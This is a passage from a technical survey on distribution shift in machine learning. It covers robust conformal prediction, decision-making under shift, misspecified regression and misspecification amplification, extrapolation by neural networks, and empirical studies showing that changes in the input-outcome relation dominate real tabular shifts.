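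The property behind Hu and colleagues' discouraging result for robust training is useful here because it means the worst-case threshold is always an ordinary threshold at a higher level, and that level depends only on φ, ρ and α. The table gives the level needed for 90 per cent coverage at four radii, and the lowest coverage each threshold can have under shifts of two sizes. All columns except the first are percentages.

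| Radius the developers chose | Threshold level (coverage without a shift) | Worst coverage, true shift 0.1 | Worst coverage, true shift 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0 | 80.5 | 68.8 |
| 0.01 | 92.6 | 84.3 | 74.1 |
| 0.1 | 96.1 | 90.0 | 82.4 |
| 0.5 | 98.5 | 94.7 | 90.0 |

A radius smaller than the true shift still helps. Cauchois and colleagues also prove a coverage bound for finite samples. If the true shift is within the radius, coverage falls short of the target by at most a constant divided by n + 1, and a small correction to α removes this shortfall.

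The required level depends on which chi-squared distance the software uses, so the definition is worth checking. Some definitions include a factor of one half, and with those the same ρ of 0.1 requires a level of 97.3 per cent. *Robust Validation* defines one version of the distance but gives the closed formula for the other.

The radius can be large even for an ordinary covariate shift. The modified chi-squared distance equals the mean squared importance weight minus one, so it is 1.72 when a single normal input shifts by one standard deviation. Protection at that radius requires a threshold level of 99.5 per cent. That level may be far higher than necessary, because the distribution of the scores can change much less than that of the inputs. If a model's errors have the same distribution at every input, covariate shift does not change the distribution of the scores.

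### Guessing the radius from variation in the data

To choose ρ, Cauchois and colleagues suppose that future data may differ from the present sample about as much as parts of that sample differ from one another. Their first procedure looks for slices of the held-out data where coverage is poor:

1. Choose a minimum size for a slice, such as a third of the data.
2. Draw many random directions in the space of inputs. Along each direction, a slice consists of the examples that lie between two parallel boundaries.
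3. For a given threshold, find the slice with the lowest coverage along each direction.
4. Raise the threshold until the worst slice has the intended coverage along nearly all directions, say 95 per cent of them.
5. Find the radius that corresponds to this threshold.

The last step is to find the coverage in the table's second column and read off the radius in the first. If the worst slices need a threshold that covers 98.5 per cent of the whole sample, the radius is 0.5. The sets then also keep their coverage under other shifts of up to that size, including shifts that don't resemble a slice.

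A faster procedure fits a linear regression of the scores on the inputs, using half of the held-out data, to find the direction in which the errors grow. It then uses the other half to set the threshold for slices along that direction. Cauchois and colleagues prove that the procedure finds the worst direction under strong assumptions, for example when the inputs are normal and the noise increases along one line. They call their approach to choosing the radius well motivated "but still heuristic", which seems right, because no slice of a sample resembles a kind of event that is absent from the sample.

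Their first tests used nine public regression datasets, random forest models and a target coverage of 95 per cent. They shifted the test inputs by varying amounts along the direction in which the inputs vary most. Ordinary conformal intervals often had coverage below the target, sometimes far below, even for small shifts. With ρ fixed at 0.01, which raises the threshold level only to about 97 per cent, average coverage stayed above 95 per cent on five datasets where the ordinary method had failed. Results were worse on most of the others.

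Cauchois and colleagues report divergences above the radius of 0.01 for all five of those datasets, though they describe the shifts as roughly the size they had prepared for. Four of the divergences are between 0.02 and 0.05, and the fifth, for the aerofoil data, is 3.65. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why the prediction sets kept their coverage. Most likely the shifts changed the inputs a lot and the errors only a little.

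The image tests are more informative because nobody designed the shift. Other researchers had built new test sets for two standard benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original instructions as closely as they could, and published models still did noticeably worse on the new pictures. Cauchois and colleagues trained a network on 70 per cent of each original dataset and held out the rest. Ordinary prediction sets meant to include the correct label 95 per cent of the time did so for only 88 per cent of 2,000 new CIFAR-10 pictures, and those meant to reach 90 per cent reached 80 per cent on 10,000 new ImageNet pictures. A third benchmark, handwritten digits with 50,000 new examples, showed a milder change.

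Robust sets had higher coverage than ordinary ones on all three benchmarks. The method of setting the radius, whether from random directions, from the regression or from a classifier that separates high scores from low ones, made little difference. Cauchois and colleagues report that the robust sets were not substantially larger than the ordinary ones, which they found somewhat surprising given how many classes ImageNet has.

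### A wider set is not a better prediction

Coverage alone is easy to achieve, so prediction sets are useful only if they are also small. A program that ignores the picture and randomly lists every possible answer 90 per cent of the time, and no answers the rest of the time, has exactly 90 per cent coverage under any shift.

Making the prediction sets larger doesn't improve the model's forecasts. If a model forecasts 20 degrees and the true temperature is 26, widening the interval from ±3 to ±7 degrees makes it include the true value, but the forecast is still 20. Cauchois and colleagues say that they aim to validate a model, not to change it. A set that contains both "pedestrian" and "no pedestrian" is a clear reason to hand the decision to a person, but it doesn't settle whether a car should brake when there is only half a second to decide.

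The extra width can also be added where it isn't needed. When the score is the size of the error, one threshold applies to every input, so raising it to cover rainy nights also widens the intervals for clear days. The regression of Chen and colleagues widens its predictions only where r(x) is small, but it requires r(x) to be known. A score that divides each error by the error expected at that input combines some of both advantages.

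### From prediction sets to decisions

*Out-of-distribution Robust Optimization* (Cai, Jiang and Li, 2024) uses a score like this to choose actions. Suppose a driver has to pick a route knowing the weather forecast but not the travel times. The driver wants a route whose total time stays below some limit with 80 per cent probability, and wants that limit to be as low as possible. The records come from summer, but the trip is in winter, for which the driver has forecasts but no travel times.

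The procedure has four steps:

1. Fit a model that predicts the time on each road from the forecast.
2. On part of the remaining data, fit a second model that predicts how large the first model's errors are likely to be on each road.
3. Weight the rest of the data by the estimated density ratio of winter to summer. Multiply all the predicted error ranges by one common factor, the smallest for which 80 per cent of the weighted records have every road within its range.
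4. For a new forecast, pick the route with the lowest worst-case time within those ranges.

In this example, the worst case is that every road takes the longest time in its range, so the last step is an ordinary shortest-route problem with those times. The ranges depend on the forecast, so the driver can be cautious about a mountain pass in snow without being cautious about it in June.

Cai and colleagues prove that actual coverage differs from the intended level by at most

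(largest weight / smallest weight)/(n + 1) + distance between the true target and the estimated one,

where n is the number of records in step 3 and the distance is the total variation distance, the most that the two distributions can differ on the probability of any event. With 1,000 records and weights that differ by up to a factor of 100, the first term alone allows an error of ten percentage points. Tibshirani and colleagues avoid this term by including the new input's own weight, at the price of occasional infinite intervals. The ranges in this method always stay finite, and the guarantee weakens instead.

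Cai and colleagues also treat *label shift*, where the distribution of outcomes changes but the distribution of inputs for a given outcome doesn't. For example, a disease may become more common while its symptoms stay the same. According to the textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), conformal prediction can handle both kinds of shift in the same way, using weights proportional to the density ratio. Under label shift that ratio depends on the outcome, and the target data don't include outcomes. Cai and colleagues therefore look for weights on the source outcomes that would produce the inputs seen in the target. The computing time grows at least as fast as the square of the number of records.

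Knowing the kind of shift can make decisions much less cautious, as a small example shows. The decision is a number between −1 and 1, and the loss is that number times an unknown c, which is an observed input z plus noise. The sensible choice is −1 when z is clearly positive, 1 when it is clearly negative, and 0 when c could have either sign. Suppose z and the noise both have a variance of 1 in the source, and the required probability is 80 per cent. Before any shift, the method chooses 0 in 60 per cent of cases. If the mean of z then rises by 2, the method chooses 0 in only 12 per cent of cases, because most inputs are now clearly positive. A robust method that guards against every distribution within the same distance of the source chooses 0 in at least 95 per cent of cases.

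The comparison is a little unfair, since the larger set contains distributions in which the relation between z and c has changed, and the first method does not protect against those. But it shows how great the disadvantage of that protection can be.

In their main simulation, Cai and colleagues moved the mean of every input by one standard deviation, although only the first input affected the cost. The table gives the coverage of sets meant to cover 80 per cent.

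| Number of inputs | No weights | Kernel mean matching | Source-versus-target classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78 | 75 | 78 |
| 4 | 55 | 84 | 81 |
| 8 | 42 | 75 | 83 |

Without weights, coverage fell sharply as Cai and colleagues added irrelevant inputs, probably because a neural network can make more kinds of error outside the range of its training data. Weights from a classifier kept coverage close to 80 per cent throughout. They write that any reasonable estimate of the weights gives a better guarantee than ignoring the shift. With two inputs, though, kernel mean matching had lower coverage than using no weights, perhaps because they ran it on only 200 examples from each distribution to save time.

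The tests also covered a grid of 40 roads and a budget problem with 20 items. The method generally had the lowest cost at the 80 per cent level, and the weights lowered that cost further. None of the four rival methods accounts for a shift, so they were easy to beat.

### Coverage when the shift is unknown

Work from 2025 and 2026 aims to keep coverage without a known density ratio or a guessed radius. How far it can succeed depends heavily on the target data available.

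One option is to assume, as group DRO does, that the target is a new mixture of familiar subpopulations. Wang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts*, adapt the prediction sets to that mixture without needing a description of the subpopulations. They report that the sets kept their coverage in tests on image and language models where ordinary conformal prediction failed. As with group DRO, a target outside these mixtures is a problem.

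Another option is to use target inputs without outcomes. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) uses the mathematics behind the Wasserstein distance to estimate how much a shift reduces coverage and to recover some of it. Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026), in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, label the target inputs with the classifier's own predictions and use those labels to set the threshold. The classifier's top prediction always gets a good score, which can make the threshold too low, so their method replaces some of these labels with random ones where the prediction is uncertain. The method reduced the loss of coverage on three image benchmarks but produced larger sets. Their lower bound on coverage depends on the classifier's loss on the source and on how far the inputs of each class have moved in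 Wasserstein distance.

If developers have a few hundred labelled examples from the target, they can set the threshold on those examples, and the original guarantee holds again with no assumption about the shift. In *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*, Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026) start from this setting and examine which cases the sets miss. In their illustration, a model has memorised 90 per cent of a population and fails on everyone else. Its sets have 90 per cent coverage, but they are wrong for the other 10 per cent, the people who needed a warning.

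To fix this, they train a second, simpler model, which they call an audit model, to predict whether the old classifier will be right. They train it on half of the labelled target examples and use the other half to set the threshold. In a two-class problem, if the old classifier picks "tumour" and the audit model gives that answer a 60 per cent chance of being right, the new probabilities are 60 per cent for a tumour and 40 per cent against. If the audit model gives it a 30 per cent chance, "no tumour" becomes the more probable class. In such cases the method does improve the prediction, but only because it has learned from new labels.

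A second version guarantees coverage separately for inputs that the audit model rates as reliable and those it rates as unreliable. The guarantee for inputs that really are unreliable depends on how accurately the audit model classifies inputs. Suppose such inputs make up a tenth of the target and the audit model misclassifies 2 per cent of all inputs. The bound then allows coverage of the truly unreliable inputs to fall from 90 to 68 per cent.

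Zhou and colleagues tested the method on microscope images of tissue. They trained the old classifier at one hospital, then took nine-tenths of the target from that hospital and one-tenth from another, with 200 to 2,000 labelled examples. Every method reached 90 per cent coverage overall, but ordinary sets covered far fewer of the images on which the old classifier was unreliable. A retrained classifier gave needlessly large sets for both easy and hard images. The audited sets covered more of the hard images than the ordinary sets did and were about as small. This was a fairly gentle test, since nine-tenths of the target had not shifted. Zhou and colleagues say the method's main weakness is with very small labelled samples, because the audit model and the threshold have to share them.

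*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) studies how many target labels are needed to get prediction sets that are reliable for every class and still small enough to use. Under its result, success without target labels may still be possible on some shifts. For instance, methods that adapt the scores to the model's uncertainty can improve the sets when the shift has a helpful structure, but without target labels, developers have to assume that structure without being able to verify it.

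## Covariate shift when the model is wrong

The methods described so far exist because ordinary training can fail after a shift. Under covariate shift, it should often still work, because the true relation p(y|x) has the lowest expected log loss at every input and therefore the lowest average loss under any distribution of inputs. A family of models is *well-specified* if it contains the true relation. With such a family and enough source data, ERM finds a model that is also right for the target.

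### When ordinary fitting is enough

Shimodaira's 2000 paper showed that no weighted fit beats the unweighted one when the family is well-specified and the sample is very large. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023), Ge, Tang and colleagues extend this to finite samples and to all methods. They prove that no method can improve on the worst-case target loss of maximum likelihood, which is ERM with log loss, by more than a constant factor. Their result does not require the importance weights to be bounded.

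Their bound on the excess loss is proportional to Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹)/n. The matrices I_S and I_T, called Fisher information, measure how precisely an example from the source or the target pins down the model's parameters. For a straight line, a source with mean 0 and variance 1, and a target shifted by μ, the expected excess squared error is about

σ²(2 + μ²)/n,

where σ² is the variance of the noise. At μ = 3 this is 11σ²/n, against 2σ²/n without a shift, so the line needs 5.5 times as much data. For the same shift, weighting reduced 10,000 training points to an effective sample size of about 1.

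A line copes so well because data anywhere help to fix it everywhere. A more flexible model needs data near the inputs it will meet. Ma, Pathak and Wainwright (2023), in *Optimally Tackling Covariate Shift in RKHS-Based Nonparametric Regression*, study kernel ridge regression, which picks the function f that minimises

average of (f(x) − y)² + λ‖f‖².

The norm ‖f‖ is large for rough functions, and λ sets the penalty on roughness. If the family contains the true function and no importance weight exceeds B, the unweighted fit has a worst-case error within a logarithmic factor of the lowest any method can reach. With D independent features, the error is of order σ²BD·log n/n, so a shift of size B raises the error about as much as dividing the sample size by B.

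This still requires some knowledge of the shift, because the best λ falls as B rises. For one common class of kernels, the best λ halves when B increases eightfold. An analyst who tunes λ on held-out source data will tend to pick the value that would be best if there were no shift, which smooths too much.

Replacing the penalty with a strict limit on roughness can also fail. Ma and colleagues construct a case where the analyst considers only functions with ‖f‖ ≤ 1 and the true function is one of them. ERM over this family has a worst-case error of order B³/n² or more, while the penalised fit has an error of about (B/n)^(2/3). If B grows in proportion to n^(2/3), ERM's worst-case error stays above some constant, while the penalised fit's error shrinks roughly as n^(−2/9). Both methods are optimal when there is no shift.

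If the weights are unbounded but have a finite mean square, Ma and colleagues go back to weighting and cap the largest weights. The capped version is again nearly optimal.

### A straight line through a curve

Suppose the true relation is y = x², the source inputs are uniform on [0, 1], and the analyst fits a straight line. The best line is x − 1/6, with a mean squared error of 0.0056. When the target inputs are uniform on [0.9, 1], the same line has a mean squared error of 0.0151. At x = 2 it predicts 1.83 instead of 4, a squared error of 4.69. The relation between input and outcome has not changed, but the line that fits best over [0, 1] is not the best line for [0.9, 1].

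Weighting can fix the second case. Inputs above 0.9 get a weight of 10 and all others a weight of 0, so with unlimited data the fit converges to 1.9x − 0.902, whose error on the target is below 0.000001. With limited data, weighting can do worse because it discards nine-tenths of the sample. If the outcomes contain noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, the unweighted line predicts better until there are about 275 training points. At x = 2, weighting cannot help because the source has no data there. Chen and colleagues' regression would return to its base distribution at that point.

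Flexible models have the same problem when they cannot represent the true function, for example when they can only fit continuous functions and the true function has a jump. Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues (2023), in *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?*, prove that in this case unweighted kernel ridge regression converges to the best approximation for the source distribution, while the weighted version converges to the best approximation for the target distribution.

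The misfit also makes weighting noisier. According to *Near-Optimal Linear Regression under Distribution Shift* (Lei, Hu and Lee, 2021), the variance of a weighted line depends on the weight at each input times the sum of the noise variance and the squared misfit there. Lei, Hu and Lee therefore shrink the weighted estimate by an amount chosen to minimise its worst-case error on the target.

### How a shift can multiply a small misfit

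To use importance weighting, the analyst must know the target distribution. *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning* (Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy, 2024) assumes that the analyst knows nothing about the target except that no importance weight exceeds C. It also assumes that some model in the family is within ε of the truth at every input, which means that model's squared error is at most ε² on any target.

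ERM may select a different model. With unlimited data, that model's average squared error on the source is at most ε², since the good model achieves that. But the error may be concentrated on inputs that are C times as common in the target, so the error on the target can reach Cε². Amortila and colleagues call this *misspecification amplification* and prove that ERM can come arbitrarily close to this limit, even with only two models to choose from.

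For example, let the true value be 0 everywhere, with ε = 0.05 and C = 100. The target consists entirely of a rare kind of input that makes up 1 per cent of the source.

| Model | Prediction, common inputs | Prediction, rare inputs | Squared error, source | Squared error, target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| B | 0 | 0.49 | 0.0024 | 0.2401 |

ERM picks B because B has a slightly lower source error, but B's target error is 96 times that of A. More source data only make it more certain that ERM picks B.

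The worst case need not occur. For the curve y = x² on [0, 1], the line x − 1/8 is never off by more than 1/8, so ε² is 0.0156. The target [0.9, 1] has C = 10, so the worst-case error is 0.156, but the ERM line's error there is only 0.0151. Even if the target shrinks towards the point x = 1 and C grows without limit, the error never exceeds 0.028. Amplification requires a family with a model like B, which is very good in most places and very bad in a few.

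### Comparing models only where they disagree

Model B wins by being slightly better on the common inputs. Amortila and colleagues remove this advantage with a method they call *disagreement-based regression*:

1. Choose a threshold τ of at least 3ε.
2. For each pair of models f and g, keep only the training examples where their predictions differ by τ or more.
3. Add up f's squared loss on those examples, subtract g's, and divide by the size of the whole sample.
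4. Score f by the largest such difference over all possible rivals g.
5. Choose the model with the lowest score.

In the example, τ is 0.15. The two models differ by 0.05 on common inputs, so the method excludes those examples. They differ by 0.44 on rare inputs, where B's loss is much higher. B's score is about 0.0024 and A's is 0, so the method chooses A. Subtracting the other model's loss cancels the noise in the outcomes, as in minimax regret.

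With high probability, the squared error on every permitted target is at most

17ε² + a constant × C·log(|F|/δ)/n,

where |F| is the number of models in the family and δ is the permitted chance of failure. The second term, which comes from the limited sample, is the same as for ERM up to a constant. The first no longer contains C. Most of the 17 arises because the method ignores differences smaller than 3ε. The chosen model can therefore be 3ε from a model that is itself ε from the truth, which gives a squared error of 16ε². In the example the bound is 0.0425 with unlimited data, well below B's error of 0.2401. For C below 17, however, ERM's own worst case of Cε² is lower than the new guarantee. Another version of the method reduces the 17 to 10 but learns more slowly from data.

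The analyst doesn't need to know ε, because a further procedure can choose τ from the data. Computation is the greater obstacle, because the filter in step 2 switches examples on and off abruptly and the usual optimisation methods do not apply. Amortila and colleagues say the method does not appear to be tractable. Their theorem covers finite families of models, and they leave open how common amplification is in practice.

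The guarantee also requires one model that is close to the truth *everywhere*. If the family's best model is close only on average over the source, no method that picks from the family can avoid amplification. For example, if the family contains only model B, every such method must pick B.

### Reinforcement learning

A system that learns from rewards often fits a *value function*, which predicts the total future reward from taking an action in a given situation. It does this through a series of regressions, each predicting the immediate reward plus γ times the best value predicted for the next situation. The factor γ is slightly below 1, so later rewards count for less. The data come from an old policy, as in off-policy evaluation, so covariate shift affects every regression.

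Amortila and colleagues insert their filter into an existing algorithm for learning from logged data. The standard guarantee is that the learned policy falls short of the best one by at most order ε√C/(1 − γ), plus a sampling term. With the filter, √C disappears from the first term, which removes a factor of ten if C = 100. The same change improves an algorithm that learns while acting.

Both results require good coverage. For logged data, this means no policy the system might learn visits any combination of situation and action more than C times as often as it appears in the data. A weaker condition limits only how much the models' errors can grow from the data to a new policy. Under that condition, earlier lower bounds show that methods that learn from a reasonable amount of data cannot avoid amplification.

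### Testing whether a model needs correction

Wen, Yu and Greiner (2014), in *Robust Learning under Uncertain Test Distributions*, use an adversary as a diagnostic. They point out that almost every model of real data is misspecified, so knowing that a model is misspecified doesn't tell an analyst whether weighting would help. Weighting is unnecessary if a linear model is close to the truth everywhere, or if a model is wrong only at a single unusual point and the target distribution doesn't concentrate there.

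The adversary reweights the training inputs with a combination of smooth bumps, or by groups such as age ranges, while keeping the average weight at one. Wen and colleagues prove under mild conditions that if a single model has the lowest loss under every such reweighting, the ordinary fit does too. The test therefore compares the worst-case loss of the ordinary fit with that of a model trained against the adversary. A gap means that no single model is best under every permitted reweighting, so correction could help.

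For the line fitted to y = x², suppose the adversary can put all the weight on any tenth of the interval. The ordinary line's worst case is 0.0151, reached at either end of the interval. The line x − 0.145 lowers it to 0.0103, so the test shows a gap.

The test can also miss a problem. The ordinary line has an error of 0.0056 on each half of the interval, and if the adversary can only move weight between the halves, no line has a lower worst case. The test therefore finds no gap, although a line fitted to the upper half alone would have an error of 0.0003 there. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that such exceptions are possible but call them contrived, and they met none in their experiments, though this one requires only a symmetrical pattern of errors.

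In tests on ten real datasets, the linear model had a significant gap on two, liver disorders and cars' fuel consumption. Weighting lowered the test loss on both. It made no significant difference where the linear model had done well, and sometimes did harm. When Wen and colleagues replaced the linear model with a flexible kernel model, the significant gaps disappeared, so choosing a better model can be an alternative to correcting for the shift.

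Whether a dataset needs correction depends on how much freedom the adversary has. Wen and colleagues report that no datasets need it when the adversary is weak enough, and all of them do when it is strong enough. The analyst still has to decide which shifts are plausible.

### Large neural networks

Replacing a straight line with a kernel model closed the gap, so a huge neural network might seem to make misspecification irrelevant. Ge and colleagues suggest that models with very many parameters make the problem "approximately" well-specified. Gogolashvili and colleagues argue that extra parameters bring a model closer to being well-specified, which makes it more robust to covariate shift.

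However, the main theorem of Ge and colleagues assumes that the training loss has a single minimum and that the sample size exceeds a threshold that grows with the number of parameters. A network with more parameters than examples can usually fit its data perfectly in many ways. Its family may contain the truth, but it also contains functions that match the truth on the source, and so have the same training loss, but differ from it elsewhere.

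Experiments with importance weights do not settle the matter. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) reports that weights affected networks early in training but that the effect then faded, consistent with a 2019 study by Byrd and Lipton. Weights made little difference to test accuracy under covariate shift, though the paper notes that its data may have been unsuitable for the question. As with group DRO on CelebA, weights have little effect on a network that fits every training example, so they can be ineffective even when the network is wrong about the target.

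*TILT* (2026) tests the opposite situation, using a network family chosen to exclude the truth. Even with the exact density ratio, the weighted fit got worse quickly as the shift grew, because the weights became so variable. *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (2026) notes that ignoring a relevant shift biases the model, but weighting for an irrelevant one adds noise. Its method first learns a representation meant to keep what predicts the outcome, then weights only for the shift that remains in that representation.

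Outside the range of the data, the kind of function a network computes matters more than the network's size. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) fits y = x² on [−3, 3] with ReLU networks, which build curves from straight pieces. More data improve the placement of the pieces inside the interval, but beyond it the last piece continues, like the straight line in the earlier example. If that piece has the curve's slope at x = 3, the network predicts 27 at x = 6, where the true value is 36.

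*Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) uses sin x on [−π, π] to show why no amount of fitting inside the interval can determine what happens outside it. A ninth-degree polynomial approximation stays within 0.007 of the sine on that interval, so modest noise hides the difference, but at x = 2π the sine is 0 and the polynomial is 11.9. In the paper's experiment, two models differed only in how the input was transformed before it reached the network. Their training losses were indistinguishable, but the choice of transformation can determine which continuation the model follows.

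Other recent tests also found poor extrapolation. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) found that a network trained on handwritten digits was inaccurate even on new kinds of input close to its training data, and did worse on more distant ones. *Why Cannot Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?* (2025) found similarly poor extrapolation for physical laws and suggests combining networks with explicit formulas.

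*Into the danger zone* (2026), however, cites a growing number of studies in scientific computing where trained networks predicted well much further from their data than pessimistic theory implies. To explain which assumptions about the true function make this possible, it considers functions that are extremely smooth in a precise mathematical sense. Its guarantees depend on how far the target extends but not on how the target's inputs are distributed within that range, so they do not require a density ratio. But they hold only if the true function is that smooth beyond the source, which source data alone cannot confirm.

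## When the link between input and outcome changes too

A model that fits the source perfectly will still be wrong about the target if the relation it learned does not hold there. Importance weighting, the regression of Chen and colleagues and the results on wrong models all assume that p(y|x) stays the same. An analyst with only unlabelled target data cannot check this assumption, because inputs without outcomes give information only about p(x).

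Amodei and colleagues call the covariate shift assumption very strong and untestable. They consider its untestability especially worrying for safety because it can lead to silent failures. Suppose a new variant of a disease makes the same symptoms twice as dangerous. The clinic's patients look the same as before, so the robust regression's error bars stay narrow, as they would for the drone in wind, and a check on the inputs finds no change. The predictions are too optimistic, but nobody finds out until the patients' outcomes are known.

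Some other assumptions are easier to test. Label shift, for example, assumes that the distribution of inputs for each outcome stays the same, so the target inputs must be a mixture of the source inputs for the different outcomes. If half of the ill patients and a tenth of the healthy ones have a fever in the source, then between 10 and 50 per cent of target patients should have a fever. A rate of 60 per cent in a large sample would refute the assumption, but a rate of 30 per cent would not confirm it. Amodei and colleagues warn that methods built on such assumptions are even more fragile when the model is misspecified.

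### Two worlds with the same data

Suppose developers train a pedestrian detector on labelled daytime pictures and will use it at night, when many pictures contain a bright upright shape that never appears by day. These shapes could all be pedestrians in reflective jackets, or they could all be road signs. The developers would have the same labelled daytime pictures and unlabelled night pictures in either case, so any method would produce the same detector. Its error rates on the shapes in the two cases add up to 100 per cent, so in at least one case it is wrong at least half the time. A robust classifier would give each shape a 0.5 probability of being a pedestrian, which avoids confident errors but cannot determine which case is true.

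Both worlds satisfy the covariate shift assumption, because the source contains no such shapes and so cannot rule out either relation. If p(y|x) can also change, the same argument applies to inputs that do appear in the source. A world in which every target label is reversed fits the source data and the target inputs just as well.

*Optimal Representations for Covariate Shift* (2022) proves a related result about representations, the features that a model computes from an input before predicting. If any method that chooses a representation from source data alone finds one that helps on some target outside the source, there are infinitely many other targets on which that representation does worse than a constant one, which carries no information about the input.

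Shai Ben-David, Tyler Lu, Teresa Luu and Dávid Pál examined in 2010 whether further conditions would be enough to make learning possible. Their theorems, which *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) sets out, concern two quantities. The first, λ, is the lowest sum of source error and target error that any single classifier in the family achieves. The second is the gap between source and target, meaning the largest difference in how often any two classifiers in the family disagree. Together they bound the error of a learned classifier:

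target error ≤ source error + λ + gap.

This follows from comparing the learned classifier with the one that achieves λ. On the target, the learned classifier can be wrong only where the other one is wrong or where the two disagree. Their disagreement rate on the target is at most their rate on the source plus the gap, and on the source they can disagree only where one of them is wrong.

Under covariate shift, a small λ or a small gap is not enough by itself, because the learned classifier's target error can still exceed one half with probability above one half. The two worlds illustrate this for a small λ. In each world, some detector is right by day and by night, so λ is zero, but the developers cannot tell which detector it is.

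For the second case, let the source inputs be the odd numbers below 1,000 and the target inputs the even ones. The classifiers are thresholds, which answer "yes" above some number, and any two thresholds disagree about as often on one set as on the other. Suppose every odd number is a "yes" and every even number a "no". Covariate shift holds because no number occurs in both sets, but a threshold that fits the source is wrong on the whole target. An analyst can estimate the gap from unlabelled inputs, but estimating λ requires target labels.

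### Five tables of real records

The theorems establish what can happen. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) measured how often it does in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, using tables of census and traffic records. Three of their datasets come from a US Census Bureau survey, and the outcomes are whether a person earns at least $50,000, has recently moved house, or has public health insurance. In the other two, the outcomes are whether a taxi ride lasts at least 30 minutes and whether a road accident is severe. The source and target are different states, cities or years.

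To separate changes in p(x) from changes in p(y|x), they used a method called DISDE, which needs labelled data from both sides. It compares the two relations on a shared distribution of inputs, with a density proportional to

s(x)t(x) / (s(x) + t(x)),

which is high only where source and target are both well represented. The method then goes from source to target in three steps:

1. Keep the source outcomes and move from the source inputs to the shared inputs.
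2. Keep the shared inputs and replace the source outcomes with target outcomes.
3. Keep the target outcomes and move from the shared inputs to the target inputs.

The second step measures the effect of p(y|x), and the other two measure the effect of p(x). Suppose a model's error rates for younger and older people are 10 and 20 per cent in the source, and 15 and 30 per cent in the target. Younger people make up nine-tenths of the source and one-tenth of the target, so each group makes up half of the shared distribution. The overall error rate starts at 11 per cent and rises to 15, 22.5 and 28.5 per cent over the three steps. The change in p(x) accounts for 10 of the 17.5 percentage points, and the change in p(y|x) for 7.5. Inputs found only in the target enter at the third step, so DISDE attributes all the extra errors on them to p(x).

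The table shows results for the seven settings that Liu and colleagues chose as illustrations. They tested 22 training methods with 200 configurations each. The last column gives R², the share of the variation in target accuracy across all these models that a linear fit on source accuracy explains.

| Prediction and shift | Fall in accuracy, points | Share due to p(y\|x) | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
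| Moving house, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Taxi rides, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
| Insurance in New York, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income, younger to older (artificial) | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

Liu and colleagues had to construct the last shift, by changing the mix of ages within California, because nearly all the natural shifts were mainly changes in p(y|x). In 87.2 per cent of the source-target pairs where accuracy fell by more than 8 points, changes in p(y|x) accounted for over half of the fall. They put this share at 80 per cent in their introduction. They give the number of pairs as 169, but that is also the number of all possible pairs in the six natural settings, so the number with such a large fall was probably smaller. Either way,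 the assumption behind covariate shift methods failed in most of the cases where a correction would have been most useful.

They suspect missing variables are the cause. A census table leaves out much of what determines a person's income, and the missing factors differ between states. A picture usually contains most of what a person needs to label it, so they expect p(y|x) to change less often in images.

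The R² column matters to developers who choose a model by its accuracy on source data. Source accuracy predicts target accuracy fairly well when changes in p(x) cause most of the drop in performance, but poorly when changes in p(y|x) do. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) instead found a strong linear trend between source and target accuracy. The two studies used different collections of shifts, so developers can't safely assume either pattern for a new dataset.

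### Robust training against ordinary training

Five of the 22 methods were forms of DRO, including chi-squared sets and group DRO. They were competitive in three settings (Hawaii, Bogotá and the change of ages) and underperformed in the other four. Their results varied widely with the configuration. Ensembles of decision trees, which make no adjustment for a shift, were competitive in six of the seven settings. Their accuracy fell about as much as other methods' did, so they probably did better on the target because they fitted the source better.

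This comparison is a little unfair to DRO because Liu and colleagues used neural networks for the DRO methods, and ordinary tree ensembles tend to beat neural networks on tabular data. Both DRO and the tree ensembles improved substantially when the researchers chose the configurations using labelled target data. Choosing them by accuracy on the worst group in the source data instead made no significant difference.

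*Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023; last revised August 2025) extends the same team's earlier study to 8 datasets, 172 pairs and 45 methods. Changes in p(y|x) were again the most common kind, and robust methods did no better than ordinary ones. The type of model and the method for choosing its configuration affected performance more than the shape or radius of the uncertainty set. Because the same researchers ran both studies, an independent replication would still be valuable.

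### Finding the missing variable

Liu and colleagues also investigated why accuracy fell between California and Puerto Rico. They fitted one model to each place, weighted both samples towards the shared distribution, and used a small decision tree to find where the two models' predictions differed. The predictions differed most for graduates in jobs such as management, business and education. These jobs depend on communication, and most people in Puerto Rico speak mainly Spanish, so the researchers added each person's English proficiency from the census survey. This reduced the fall in accuracy from 10.3 points to 2.1.

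Adding the new variable turned much of the change in p(y|x) into a change in p(x), as a wind sensor would for the drone. The same variable did not significantly improve results in South Dakota, so each target may need its own explanation. The search also requires labelled target data, so it can be used to repair a model after a failure but not to prepare one for an unknown shift.

### Shifts that follow a linear system

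Some methods allow p(y|x) to change but assume a structure for the change. *Anchor regression*, which Rothenhäusler and colleagues published in 2021, requires training data from several known environments, such as hospitals. For a linear model with coefficients b, let μ_e(b) be the average error in environment e, σ_e²(b) the variance of the errors around that average, and w_e the environment's share of the data. Training minimises

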